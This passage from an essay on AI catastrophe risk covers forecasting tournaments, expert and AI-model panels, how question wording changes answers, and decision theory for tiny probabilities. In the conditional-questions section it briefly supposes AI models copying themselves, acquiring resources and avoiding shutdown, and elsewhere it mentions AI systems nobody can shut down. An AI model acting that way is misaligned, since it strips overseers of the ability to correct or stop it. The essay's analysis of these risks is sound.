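| AI makes stage 1 certain | 100% | 50% | 20% | 80% | 8% |
| AI doubles success at stage 3 | 90% | 50% | 40% | 80% | 14.4% |

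A model that never fails at the first stage adds less than one percentage point to the probability of catastrophe, however alarming that success would sound in a headline. Improvement at the third stage can double the probability, even if the model still fails there more often than it succeeds. Test scores mean little until the bottleneck stage has been identified. Improvement at that stage can also shift the bottleneck to another, where the next improvement may need to come to have much effect.

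Repeated attempts make a chain more likely to succeed at least once. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, 1,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success, and AI agents can make attempts for very little money. But attempts are rarely independent. A defender who fixes a flaw after the tenth attempt may defeat the other 990, and defenders can also use AI to find flaws.

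Jackson and colleagues warn that existing cyber models are built around human attackers whose abilities change slowly. The models cannot adequately represent an AI system that chooses its own targets, or a capability that improves between assessments. Their output is usually an amount of money, so to get to 800 million deaths, an analyst would have to add steps such as the long failure of power, food and water supplies across many countries. There are no trials of those steps and hardly any records.

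## What forecasters say, and how the question changes the answer

Nobody can run a trial of the later steps towards an AI catastrophe, so most published probabilities are people's judgements. They depend on who answers and, to a surprising degree, on how the question is asked.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI or on other dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics. Participants first made forecasts in private, then discussed them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. In the fourth and last stage, members of each merged team read another team's arguments and then gave their final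 forecasts.

The institute paid cash prizes to participants whose explanations their teammates found most useful. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in *#200*, a podcast interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), that the debate achieved little.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction through AI, first forecast | 0.5% | 6% |
| Extinction through AI, final forecast | 0.38% | 3% |
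| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Death of at least 10% of people within five years, from any cause | 9% | 20% |

The gap between experts and superforecasters on AI halved in percentage points, but the experts' final figure was still about eight times as high. Karger gave little weight even to this change, because people who have been talking to each other don't give independent estimates, and news during the tournament may have changed the experts' views. Some exchanges stalled when an expert cited Toby Ord's estimates and a superforecaster answered that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence.

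The AI experts also disagreed widely among themselves. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction through AI was 3%, but a quarter of them put it at 0.25% or less and another quarter at 12% or more.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when no result would arrive soon enough to embarrass them by proving them wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and they overestimated how worried others were. Both findings fit this explanation, though the difference between near and distant forecasts would also fit a sincere belief that the danger will come late.

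Neither group was a random sample. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which gives high priority to extinction risks, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. But the most worried experts may have been too busy to spend four months on forecasts. Three superforecasters told Karger they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong, so the superforecasters who did may have been more worried than those who didn't.

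### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median estimate was a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction through AI. Both figures fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample first saw ten examples of probabilities, including a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in "1 in X" for each risk. The median probability of extinction by 2100 was now 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower than 5%. For extinction through AI, the median was 1 in 30 million.

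The follow-up changed both the format of the answer and the examples beside it, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The examples clearly mattered, because when the institute later removed the least likely ones, several people chose the least likely one that remained. They may have meant only that extinction was as unlikely as anything on the list.

Neither figure looks like a considered estimate. If the yearly risk of extinction from an asteroid is about one in a billion, as officials assumed in the collider debate, the risk by 2100 is about 1 in 13 million. An answer of 1 in 15 million is therefore lower than the risk from asteroids alone, before adding nuclear war, disease or AI. But asking for percentages may push answers too high, because few people use fractions of 1% in daily life. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission,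 called herself an optimist about extinction through AI and put the chance at about 15%.

The experts' 3% may also be a product of the format. As of September 2024, the institute had not repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters. The effect might be smaller for them, since superforecasters handle probabilities constantly and many of the experts already had views on these risks. But wording can affect specialists' answers too. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes a survey that asked some AI researchers for the year by which an event would have a given probability, and others for its probability by a given year. The two questions are logically equivalent, but the answers differed for every event in the survey.

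An effect on experts one-thousandth as large as the effect on the public would still lower a 3% estimate to 0.004%. A twofold effect would hardly matter to the argument. No one has run the experiment on experts, so the size of the effect on them is unknown. Any result would be evidence about how people answer questions, and the danger from AI could still be high or low.

The format of a probability also affects how readers judge it. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally see "1 in 20" as riskier than "5%". A journalist who rewrites an expert's "5%" as "1 in 20" can therefore make the same forecast more alarming.

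### The figures in late 2026

The institute now runs a standing panel, which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. It began with 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere. In the ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked the panel about a catastrophe that met the tournament's threshold, the death of a tenth of humanity within five years.

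Panellists also gave separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute added forecasts by AI models, which its paper *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces as the Automated AI Risk Outlook. Four leading models each forecast the risk, and the institute publishes the median.

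| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI: expert panel | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| The same, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| The same, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI: AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause: expert panel | not given | 4.2% | 10% |
| Catastrophe from any cause: AI models | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |

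The AI models' figure for 2050 is three times the experts'. Part of the difference may come from timing, since the panel finished before the summer's break-ins and the models made their forecasts on 10 September. The questions were also similar but not identical. The individual models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

The institute argues that the models can be trusted because one of them matched superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark in July 2026. That result is good evidence of how well the model forecasts events that resolve soon, but much weaker evidence of how well it forecasts 2050. The four models' forecasts are also not independent, because two of the models come from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, and all four probably learned from much of the same writing about AI risk, including earlier human forecasts.

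The panel gave much higher probabilities for smaller disasters. For an AI-driven event by 2050 with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, the Forecasting Research Institute reports a median of 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Superforecasters gave the highest estimate here, so their low figures for extinction do not come from a belief that AI is harmless.

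Even specialists can misreport a panel's forecasts. In the first LEAP survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people to predict how panellists would later describe the pace of AI progress. The institute misread the answers and had to revise its report after readers pointed out the mistake, according to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*. A prediction that 20% of a panel will call progress rapid is different from a 20% chance that progress will be rapid.

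### Eighteen risks above 10%

The most alarming recent figures come from the study by Saeri and colleagues at MIT and the University of Queensland. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance by 2030 if nothing changed, including 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks.

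Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported the two highest figures as a one-in-five chance that AI would acquire dangerous weapons capabilities or do harm on a scale that might kill millions. But the study defined catastrophe so broadly that an outcome could qualify without killing anyone. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists ten areas of harm the experts considered, including financial loss, privacy and democratic norms. Even the study's threshold for deaths, one million, was about 1/800 of the expert panel's.

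The remaining gap is puzzling. The panel's experts thought that if AI did cause an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, there was a one-in-four chance that it would happen by 2031. Multiplied by their 62%, that implies a probability of about 16% by that date. The Delphi experts gave a higher probability to a single category of risk, even though their threshold was the same for financial damage and much higher for deaths.

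The intangible harms probably explain some of this, and the choice of average may explain some too. The Delphi study reports means, while the panel reports medians. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 90%, the median is 1% and the mean is 9.9%. So the two studies could report very different numbers even if their experts held similar views.

Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the probabilities of the 18 risks, because they did not ask for a combined probability and the risks are probably correlated. Some categories also overlap, since an AI-designed bioweapon fits under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85% if the risks were independent and each had a 10% probability, but 21.5% if the smaller risks could happen only when the largest one did.

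Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of expert belief and warn that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk across the 10% threshold. The figures are more useful for comparing risks than for forecasting how often each disaster would happen.

### Checking a forecast that nobody can score

Forecasting tournaments normally work by giving people feedback on their accuracy. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, point out that this is difficult for existential risk, because feedback is slow and good short-term substitutes are hard to find. Even waiting until 2100 would not help much. If humanity is still alive then, the superforecasters will have given that outcome a 99.6% chance and the experts 97%, so it will barely help show which group was more accurate.

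One partial solution is to score the same people on questions that resolve sooner. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
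| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more severely. Each of the four results was two to four times as probable on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. If the results were independent, the combined factor would be about 65, but it is probably closer to that of a single result because all four reflect the unexpectedly fast improvement of large language models.

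The experts did worse on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it actually cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

Accuracy on these short-term questions was also unrelated to beliefs about extinction, so we can't use the early results to choose between 0.38% and 3%.

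The underestimates should still affect how people use the superforecasters' number. In the tournament, superforecasters put the probability of extinction through AI by 2100 at 0.38%, but said it would more than quadruple, to over 1.5%, if artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) arrived by 2070. Anyone who now thinks such AI is nearly certain to arrive by 2070 should start from something like the higher figure, which is still only half the experts' 3%.

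Experts outside the tournament have also underestimated how fast AI would improve. In the epidemic study the previous section describes, the median respondent thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that AI models had already done so.

### Consistency across dates, scenarios and sizes

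A set of forecasts can be wrong even if no single one can be scored, because the probabilities have to be consistent with each other. The simplest rule is that a probability can't fall as the deadline moves later or the definition widens. For example, extinction can't be more probable than the death of at least 10% of humanity.

A forecaster's probabilities for different dates also imply how the risk changes between them. The AI models' figures imply a risk of 0.01% over the first twelve months, an average of almost 0.3% a year between 2030 and 2050, and about half that annual rate afterwards. This could be reasonable if dangerous systems arrive in the 2030s and people who survive them learn how to control later ones, but anyone who doesn't expect that has a reason to reject the figures.

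If the expert panel's slow and rapid scenarios were the only two possibilities, its overall forecast would be the average of its forecasts for each, weighted by how likely each scenario is. The overall forecast for 2050 is 2%, compared with 1% under slow progress and 5% under rapid progress, which implies a 25% chance of rapid progress. The 2030 forecasts imply 24%, but the 2100 forecasts imply 38%. These chances should match, because the scenarios describe AI in 2030 whichever year the catastrophe forecast runs to. The mismatch is mild, and rounding, the use of medians and the possibilities between slow and rapid progress could all account for it.

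The panel's forecasts for disasters of different sizes show that the experts can't simply be extrapolating from accidents. If the probabilities followed a power law with an exponent of 0.5, the more pessimistic of the two exponents used for AI disasters earlier, the panel's 62% for an event with at least 50 deaths would imply about a 0.02% chance of an event that kills 820 million people by 2050. The panel put that chance at 2%, more than 80 times as high. Either the experts think the largest disasters have a separate cause, such as AI systems that nobody can shut down, or they have overestimated the chance of an event that is hard to imagine.

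Passing these tests doesn't make a forecast accurate. A person who puts every AI risk at zero is perfectly consistent.

The tournament also tried to reward effort on questions that would not resolve in time. Besides giving their own forecasts, participants predicted what the superforecasters and experts would say. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about a test of this method with 1,500 members of the public and questions whose answers soon became known. People paid for predicting superforecasters' answers did about as well as people paid for accuracy, and both groups did better than people with no incentive. But the method rewards agreement with a group, so if superforecasters share a mistaken view of AI, a participant earns more by repeating it.

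### Conditional questions

Forecasters can also state in advance what would change their minds. Suppose someone puts extinction through AI at 2% and says that a certain warning sign, which has a 10% chance of appearing by 2030, would raise the figure to 11%. The two possibilities have to average out to 2%, so if the sign does not appear, the figure must fall to 1%:

0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 1% = 2%

A forecaster who would become more worried if the warning appeared, but no less worried if it didn't, has made an arithmetical mistake. In 2030, others can check whether the forecaster has changed the estimate as promised.

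A question about a future event is most informative when the event has a reasonable chance of happening and would greatly change a forecaster's mind. To find such questions, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. They asked each person to name events that would substantially change their estimate of the risk of extinction through AI, and turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their own estimate of that risk.

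Among questions that would resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. The factor of nine is rough because only eight people rated the questions. One of the best was whether AI systems would take basic rights from many people at once, for instance by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year. A well-known bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test, which checks whether a machine can imitate a human in conversation, was much less informative to the superforecasters.

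Even good questions may not lead the two sides to agree. In a later project, 22 people who disagreed about AI risk spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the subject. According to Karger, the worried group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. In expectation, the answer to the best near-term question would close only about one percentage point of that gap by 2030.

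The sceptics said, for example, that they would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if an independent body found that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But they gave such a finding only a 1% chance by 2030, and without it their estimate would fall only to about 0.09%.

Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in almost all economically important areas by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the worried group gave a 40% chance of extinction or a similarly terrible outcome from AI, and the sceptics gave 30%. Two people's estimates of the risk this century can therefore differ by a factor of 250 even when they nearly agree that the technology is dangerous.

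### The case against using the numbers in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor republished *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* in 2026 and added that the latest estimates were no more rigorous than those of 2024. They object to using extinction probabilities to justify laws that restrict people, such as limits on releasing AI models for anyone to download. They have no objection to forecasting in general, and Narayanan co-wrote the paper that introduced the expert panel.

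They argue that a forecaster can defend a probability in only three ways: with past cases, with a tested theory, or with personal judgement. Extinction through AI has no close past cases and no tested theory. That leaves judgement, which needs a relevant track record. An excellent record of predicting elections would not persuade anyone to believe a forecaster who announced that aliens would land within a year.

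Narayanan and Kapoor also think a forecaster's track record can't show whether they exaggerate rare dangers. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who is identical except that they never give a probability below 1%. If the two forecast separate sets of events, with probabilities across the full range, it would take around a hundred million forecasts before we would expect the first to score reliably better under one common scoring rule.

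That number depends on mixing rare events with ordinary ones. If a forecaster always gives a 1% chance to events that really happen once in a million cases, 300 such questions should be enough to expose the error. About three of the events should happen if the forecaster is right, and almost certainly none will. Karger proposes research like this on events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning or falling fridges. But this would not solve the alien problem, because skill at estimating deaths from lightning may not carry over to AI.

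Some people suspect that the published probabilities are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules also impose an unlimited penalty on anyone who gives 0% to an event that happens, which encourages forecasters to round up. These biases are plausible, but nobody has measured their size, and the clearest errors in the tournament's AI forecasts were underestimates.

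The main reply is that a government can't avoid relying on a probability, because every decision implies one. Suppose a rule would cost $10 billion and halve the chance of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. The rule is worth its cost only if the chance of the disaster is above 2%. A minister who rejects the rule because of its cost is acting as if the chance were below 2%, even if nobody has estimated it. Karger makes a similar point about US congressional hearings on AI, where speakers assume that the risk is large enough to matter but rarely say how large they think it is.

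*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the problem to the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. The engineers also had no large statistical trials to cite. Managers often have only imprecise and disputed expert judgements to help them choose between options, including doing nothing.

This reply answers the claim that governments can do without probabilities, but not fully the complaint about legitimacy. A minister may need a number to make a decision and still owe the public a better reason than the median of a survey. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus, argues that explicit probabilities make people more accountable because others can track who has been accurate. That works for predictions about AI progress, but for extinction it works only indirectly,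 through the conditional questions and the checks for consistency.

When forecasters disagree, Karger advises decision-makers to try both groups' figures and see whether the choice changes. Suppose the two estimates for the trillion-dollar disaster were 0.38% and 3%. A rule that halved the risk would be worth adopting on either estimate if it cost $1 billion, and on neither if it cost $100 billion. For something like the $10 billion rule, the choice depends on which estimate the minister believes, so more research would be most valuable there.

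Narayanan and Kapoor advise choosing policies that work across a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Many measures would pass, including better security at AI companies. But a government that adopts the second condition is in effect planning for a risk of about zero. It would have to reject the $1 billion rule if preventing the disaster were the rule's only benefit, although even the sceptical estimate of 0.38% would justify it.

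## How much weight a very small probability deserves

A rule that costs $1 billion and halves a 0.38% chance of losing $1 trillion prevents an expected loss of $1.9 billion. By the same arithmetic, the rule would be just as worthwhile if the disaster were a million times less likely and a million times as bad. Many people who accept the first calculation hesitate to accept the second, and philosophers and economists disagree about whether that hesitation is justified.

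### The expected-value rule

Both calculations use the expected-value rule, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option and favours the option with the highest total. If a rescue service can either save ten people for certain or take a 50% chance of saving 30, the rule favours the gamble, because 0.5 × 30 = 15, which is more than ten.

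One argument for the rule is that following it does more good in the long run. A service that faced this choice 1,000 times and always gambled would save about 15,000 people instead of 10,000. But as Kosonen points out in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), this argument works only if the gamble pays off often enough. A one-in-a-trillion chance taken 1,000 times will almost certainly never pay off, so refusing it is the policy most likely to turn out best. Zhao defends the rule differently in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, arguing that all but the most risk-averse people would want to follow it every time if they thought about a long series of moral decisions together.

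Another argument starts from conditions that reasonable preferences seem to meet. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences meet four such conditions acts as if maximising the expected amount of some quantity, called utility.

- *Completeness*: given any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
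- *Independence*: someone who prefers tea to coffee also prefers a coin flip between tea and water to a coin flip between coffee and water.
- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is better than B, and another is worse.

People who break these conditions can lose money. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up with the original item and less cash.

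Utility doesn't have to rise in proportion to lives or dollars, though. A person can meet all four conditions and still think that saving two billion lives is less than twice as good as saving one billion. Kosonen adds that the standard conditions require utility to have a limit, which is a problem for anyone who uses them to defend gambles on unlimited stakes.

### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky named this problem in 2007, and Bostrom turned it into a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging* (2009). A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back more money the next day. Pascal puts the chance that the man is honest at 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times what the wallet contains. Pascal replies that he is much less likely to receive such a large sum.

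The mugger then claims to have magical powers and offers Pascal extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has these powers and will keep any promise, however extravagant, at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The money in his wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days, so Pascal expects to gain 100 days by giving up one, and he hands over the wallet.

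Pascal's mistake was to give one probability for promises of any size. However low it was, the mugger could have promised enough extra days to outweigh it, and the promise would still have been finite. Pascal's reply about the money was better, because if his confidence fell at least as fast as the promised reward grew, no promise would be large enough to persuade him.

Another defence is that a different stranger might give the same reward to people who keep their wallets. If that is equally likely, the two possibilities cancel out, as they do for the dropped pencil in the collider debate. This defence works best when only the mugger's word connects the payment to the reward. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger appeals to humanity's future instead, so nobody has to believe in magic to accept the size of the stakes. If the Earth stays habitable for a billion years and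 supports a billion people at a time, about ten quadrillion people could still be born. An action that lowered the chance of extinction by one in ten quadrillion would then save one future life on average.

### The devil's trades

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every way of handling such cases has an unwelcome implication. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten times as many years but is 0.1% less likely to work, and then keeps repeating the offer.

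| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | about 0.5 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade looks excellent, but someone who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night. There are three kinds of theory about how to value gambles. A *reckless* theory recommends every trade, which implies that a tiny chance of a vast payoff is better than any sure benefit. A *timid* theory recommends against at least one trade, even if the devil multiplies the payoff by a trillion instead of ten. The third kind rejects transitivity and implies that each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first.

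Timidity requires rejecting some trades that look clearly good, even though it sounds like common sense. Suppose a raffle ticket has a 10% chance of winning, and a win saves 1,000 lives. An upgrade makes a win save 10,000 lives, except that one win in 100 goes wrong and saves only 999. The next upgrade changes these numbers to 100,000 and 998. Each upgrade multiplies the usual result of a win by ten and, in the unlikely bad case, saves one fewer life than before. After 1,000 upgrades, the ticket has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise saves nobody. Anyone who thinks the original ticket was at least as good as this one has to reject one of the upgrades, and it is hard to see which.

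### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, accepts the reckless option, which he calls *fanaticism*. His first argument has the same structure as the devil's trades and doesn't assume the expected-value rule:

1. Start with saving one life for certain.
2. A 99.9999% chance of saving ten billion lives is better.
3. The same is true at every later stage. Lowering the probability by one part in a million is worth it if the number of lives saved rises enough.
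4. After about 21 million such steps, the probability is below one in a billion. With more steps it can fall as low as we like.
5. By transitivity, the last gamble is better than saving one life for certain.

Wilkinson admits that a critic can reject the third step, but he argues that such a critic must accept one of two consequences. The critic holds that no payoff, however large, makes a one-in-a-trillion chance of it better than saving a life for certain. If such a chance could still be better than a smaller sure benefit, such as curing a headache, then multiplying all the values in a comparison by the same number can reverse the ranking, even though the gambles keep the same structure. If it could not beat even the smallest sure benefit, then somewhere between one in a trillion and certainty there are two almost identical probabilities where a trivial benefit at the higher one is at least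 as good as an astronomical benefit at the lower one.

Wilkinson considers his last argument the strongest. Suppose we care about the total value of everything that ever happens, and we are extremely unsure how much value there was in the ancient Indus Valley. Saving one life for certain raises the total to a given level only if it would otherwise have fallen just short. If our uncertainty is wide enough, that is less likely than winning the long shot. The long shot then gives us at least as good a chance of reaching every level, so even a cautious person should prefer it. But a critic of fanaticism who learned exactly what had happened in the Indus Valley would go back to preferring to save one life for certain, whatever had happened there. Wilkinson thinks it absurd to hold a preference that we know we would drop once we learned the facts, whatever they were.

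This argument requires a particular kind of very wide uncertainty. It also requires people to care about the total value in the universe rather than the difference they make. That difference would be the same whatever happened in the Indus Valley.

Kowalczyk, in *Saving Fanaticism*, reaches a similar conclusion using the example of a rescue at sea. A captain can either save the one person on a small island for certain or take a one-in-three chance of saving the four people on a large one. Suppose all five are equally likely to be the person on the small island. Each then has a 3 in 15 chance of survival if the captain heads for the small island and a 4 in 15 chance if he heads for the large one, so all five should want him to head for the large one. Learning who is on which island doesn't seem to change which choice is better. The same reasoning works for any probability of reaching the large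 island if enough people live there.

Kowalczyk also explains why people may reasonably hesitate. Suppose an expert puts the chance that a donation saves 100 quadrillion lives at 1 in 80 quadrillion. If the estimate is off by as little as 1 in 100 quadrillion in either direction, the donation could save anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25 lives on average. We could accept fanaticism in principle and still not know whether this donation is better than saving one person for certain.

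A middle position neither requires fanaticism nor forbids it. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, thinks people who dislike fanatical conclusions should give up completeness and allow that a person may have no preference between some long shots and some sure benefits, without regarding them as equally good. This avoids several of the paradoxes but gives little help to someone who has to choose between such options.

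### Ignoring small probabilities

Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714 that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (Monton 2019) defends this rule, and the philosopher Nick Smith has defended a version of it. In the Pascal's mugging thought experiment, the rule would let Pascal refuse to hand over his wallet without disputing the powers the mugger claims to have.

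The main trouble with ignoring very small probabilities is that people can divide one large risk into many small ones. Suppose a chemical plant has ten million valves, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of poisoning the nearby town. An engineer who ignored anything below one in 100 million would ignore every valve, although the town faced a risk of about 1%. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a forum post that defends ignoring small probabilities, notes the same problem with driving. Someone who dismissed the danger of each mile could drive 500 miles without a seat belt, even though they would have worn one for a single 500-mile trip.

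The post's solution is to add up the risks of similar decisions and apply the threshold to the total. This works for seat belts, because the lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100. But somebody has to decide which risks belong together: one driver's trips this year, one driver's trips over a lifetime, or everyone's trips.

Describing an outcome in more detail causes a similar difficulty. A 50% chance of ten happy years can also be described as millions of tiny chances, one for each way those years might go, and a simple threshold would discard them all. In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) makes it a central objection to such rules that they depend on how we divide up the possibilities. Beckstead and Thomas suggest a better version, which ranks the outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extreme ends, except to break ties. This version doesn't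 discard the happy years, but it is still timid, so it has to refuse some excellent trades.

Smith argues that real people can't calculate with unlimited precision, so a sensible rule must let them treat a probability close enough to zero as zero. Wilkinson replies that people couldn't apply that threshold precisely either, so the rule would also have to let them ignore probabilities slightly above it. The same argument would then raise each new threshold, until people could ignore everything.

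### Limits on value and aversion to risk

We could instead limit how good an outcome can be. Suppose the value of saving N people is N/(N + 1 billion), which rises towards 1 but never reaches it. A one-in-a-million chance of saving any number of people is then never worth more than saving about 1,000 for certain, and the mugger can't raise the value of his offer past that limit by promising to save more people.

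Under this formula, however, saving one more person after nine billion others is worth only a hundredth as much as saving the first. If the ceiling applies to all the value in the universe, it also makes our choices depend on places we can never affect. Beckstead and Thomas object that greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people can't become trivial just because wonderful things happened in distant galaxies long ago. They find a limit on how bad things can get even harder to accept, since an extra year of suffering doesn't seem to matter less because many others came before it.

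The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory changes the weight given to probabilities but not the value of outcomes. A chance p of a prize counts as r(p), where the function r depends on the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance counts as 25%, and Pascal's 1 in 10 quadrillion counts as 1 in 10³². But the mugger can still win by promising more than 10³² happy days, so Buchak's rule stops him only if value also has an upper limit.

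For disasters, Buchak's rule has the opposite effect. A cautious person gives extra weight to bad outcomes, so with the same function a one-in-a-million chance of ruin counts as about two in a million. Under this rule, risk aversion is a reason to worry more about improbable catastrophes. Richard Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs have argued that only people who maximise expected utility are rational, but Buchak rejects their arguments in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*.

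### Planning for the worst case

Another approach is to ignore probabilities and choose the option whose worst possible result is least bad. The economist John Harsanyi tested this worst-case rule with the example of a New Yorker who has two job offers, a dull, badly paid one at home and a good one in Chicago. The worst result of flying to Chicago is dying in a plane crash, so the rule requires staying in New York, however unlikely a crash is.

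Precautionary principles, which call for action against serious threats before anyone has proved them, run into trouble when both options are dangerous. As Sunstein points out, slow approval of new drugs protects patients from side effects but leaves others to die of diseases the drugs could have treated. Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro noted in 1994 that a system that could push asteroids away from the Earth could also push them towards it. A strict precautionary principle would forbid both building the system and going without it.

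The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a narrower version of the precautionary principle, which applies only when people have no reliable probabilities, would gain little that they care about by taking the risk, and face an unacceptable outcome if they take it. These limits make the principle much more plausible, but applying it still requires a rough judgement of probability, because someone has to decide which threats are realistic enough to count.

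### Weitzman, Nordhaus and fat tails

Very small probabilities can dominate a decision when the possible losses grow as fast as their probabilities shrink. Suppose there is a 1% chance of losing $1 trillion, a 0.5% chance of losing $2 trillion, a 0.25% chance of losing $4 trillion, and so on forever. Each possibility adds $10 billion to the expected loss, so the total has no limit. If the probability fell by three quarters at each step instead of by half, the total would be only $20 billion. Economists say that a distribution has a *fat tail* when the probability of extreme results falls slowly.

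In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman applied this idea to climate change. He showed that a fat tail can arise simply because there are too few observations to rule out extreme warming. Standard economic models also assume that an extra dollar becomes more valuable without limit as people approach complete poverty. Combined with a fat tail, this assumption can make the expected benefit of saving a dollar for the future infinite, a result Weitzman called the *dismal theorem*. He did not conclude that society should spend everything on the climate, because he thought some limit on the possible loss must apply. But the right amount to spend would then depend heavily on that limit, which nobody knows.

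William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel Prize for work on the economics of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is very fat, people are extremely averse to the worst outcomes, and society can't learn and change course in time. He also objected that, under Weitzman's assumptions, people would give up almost all their income to remove a minuscule chance of a deadly asteroid, when in fact nobody would.

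Nordhaus's objection is convincing against an infinite expected loss, but Weitzman's point about the limit still holds. If disasters that kill at least 50 people follow a power law with an exponent of 0.5, their average death toll depends mostly on events that have never happened. The average is about 140,000 if no disaster can kill more than 100 million people, and about 1.3 million if the worst can kill 8.2 billion.

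### When is a probability too small to act on?

Everyday precautions give some idea of what people treat as reasonable. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) provides the figures for driving and cycling. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated the voting figure, which is an average for the 2008 US presidential election.

| Chance | Event | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
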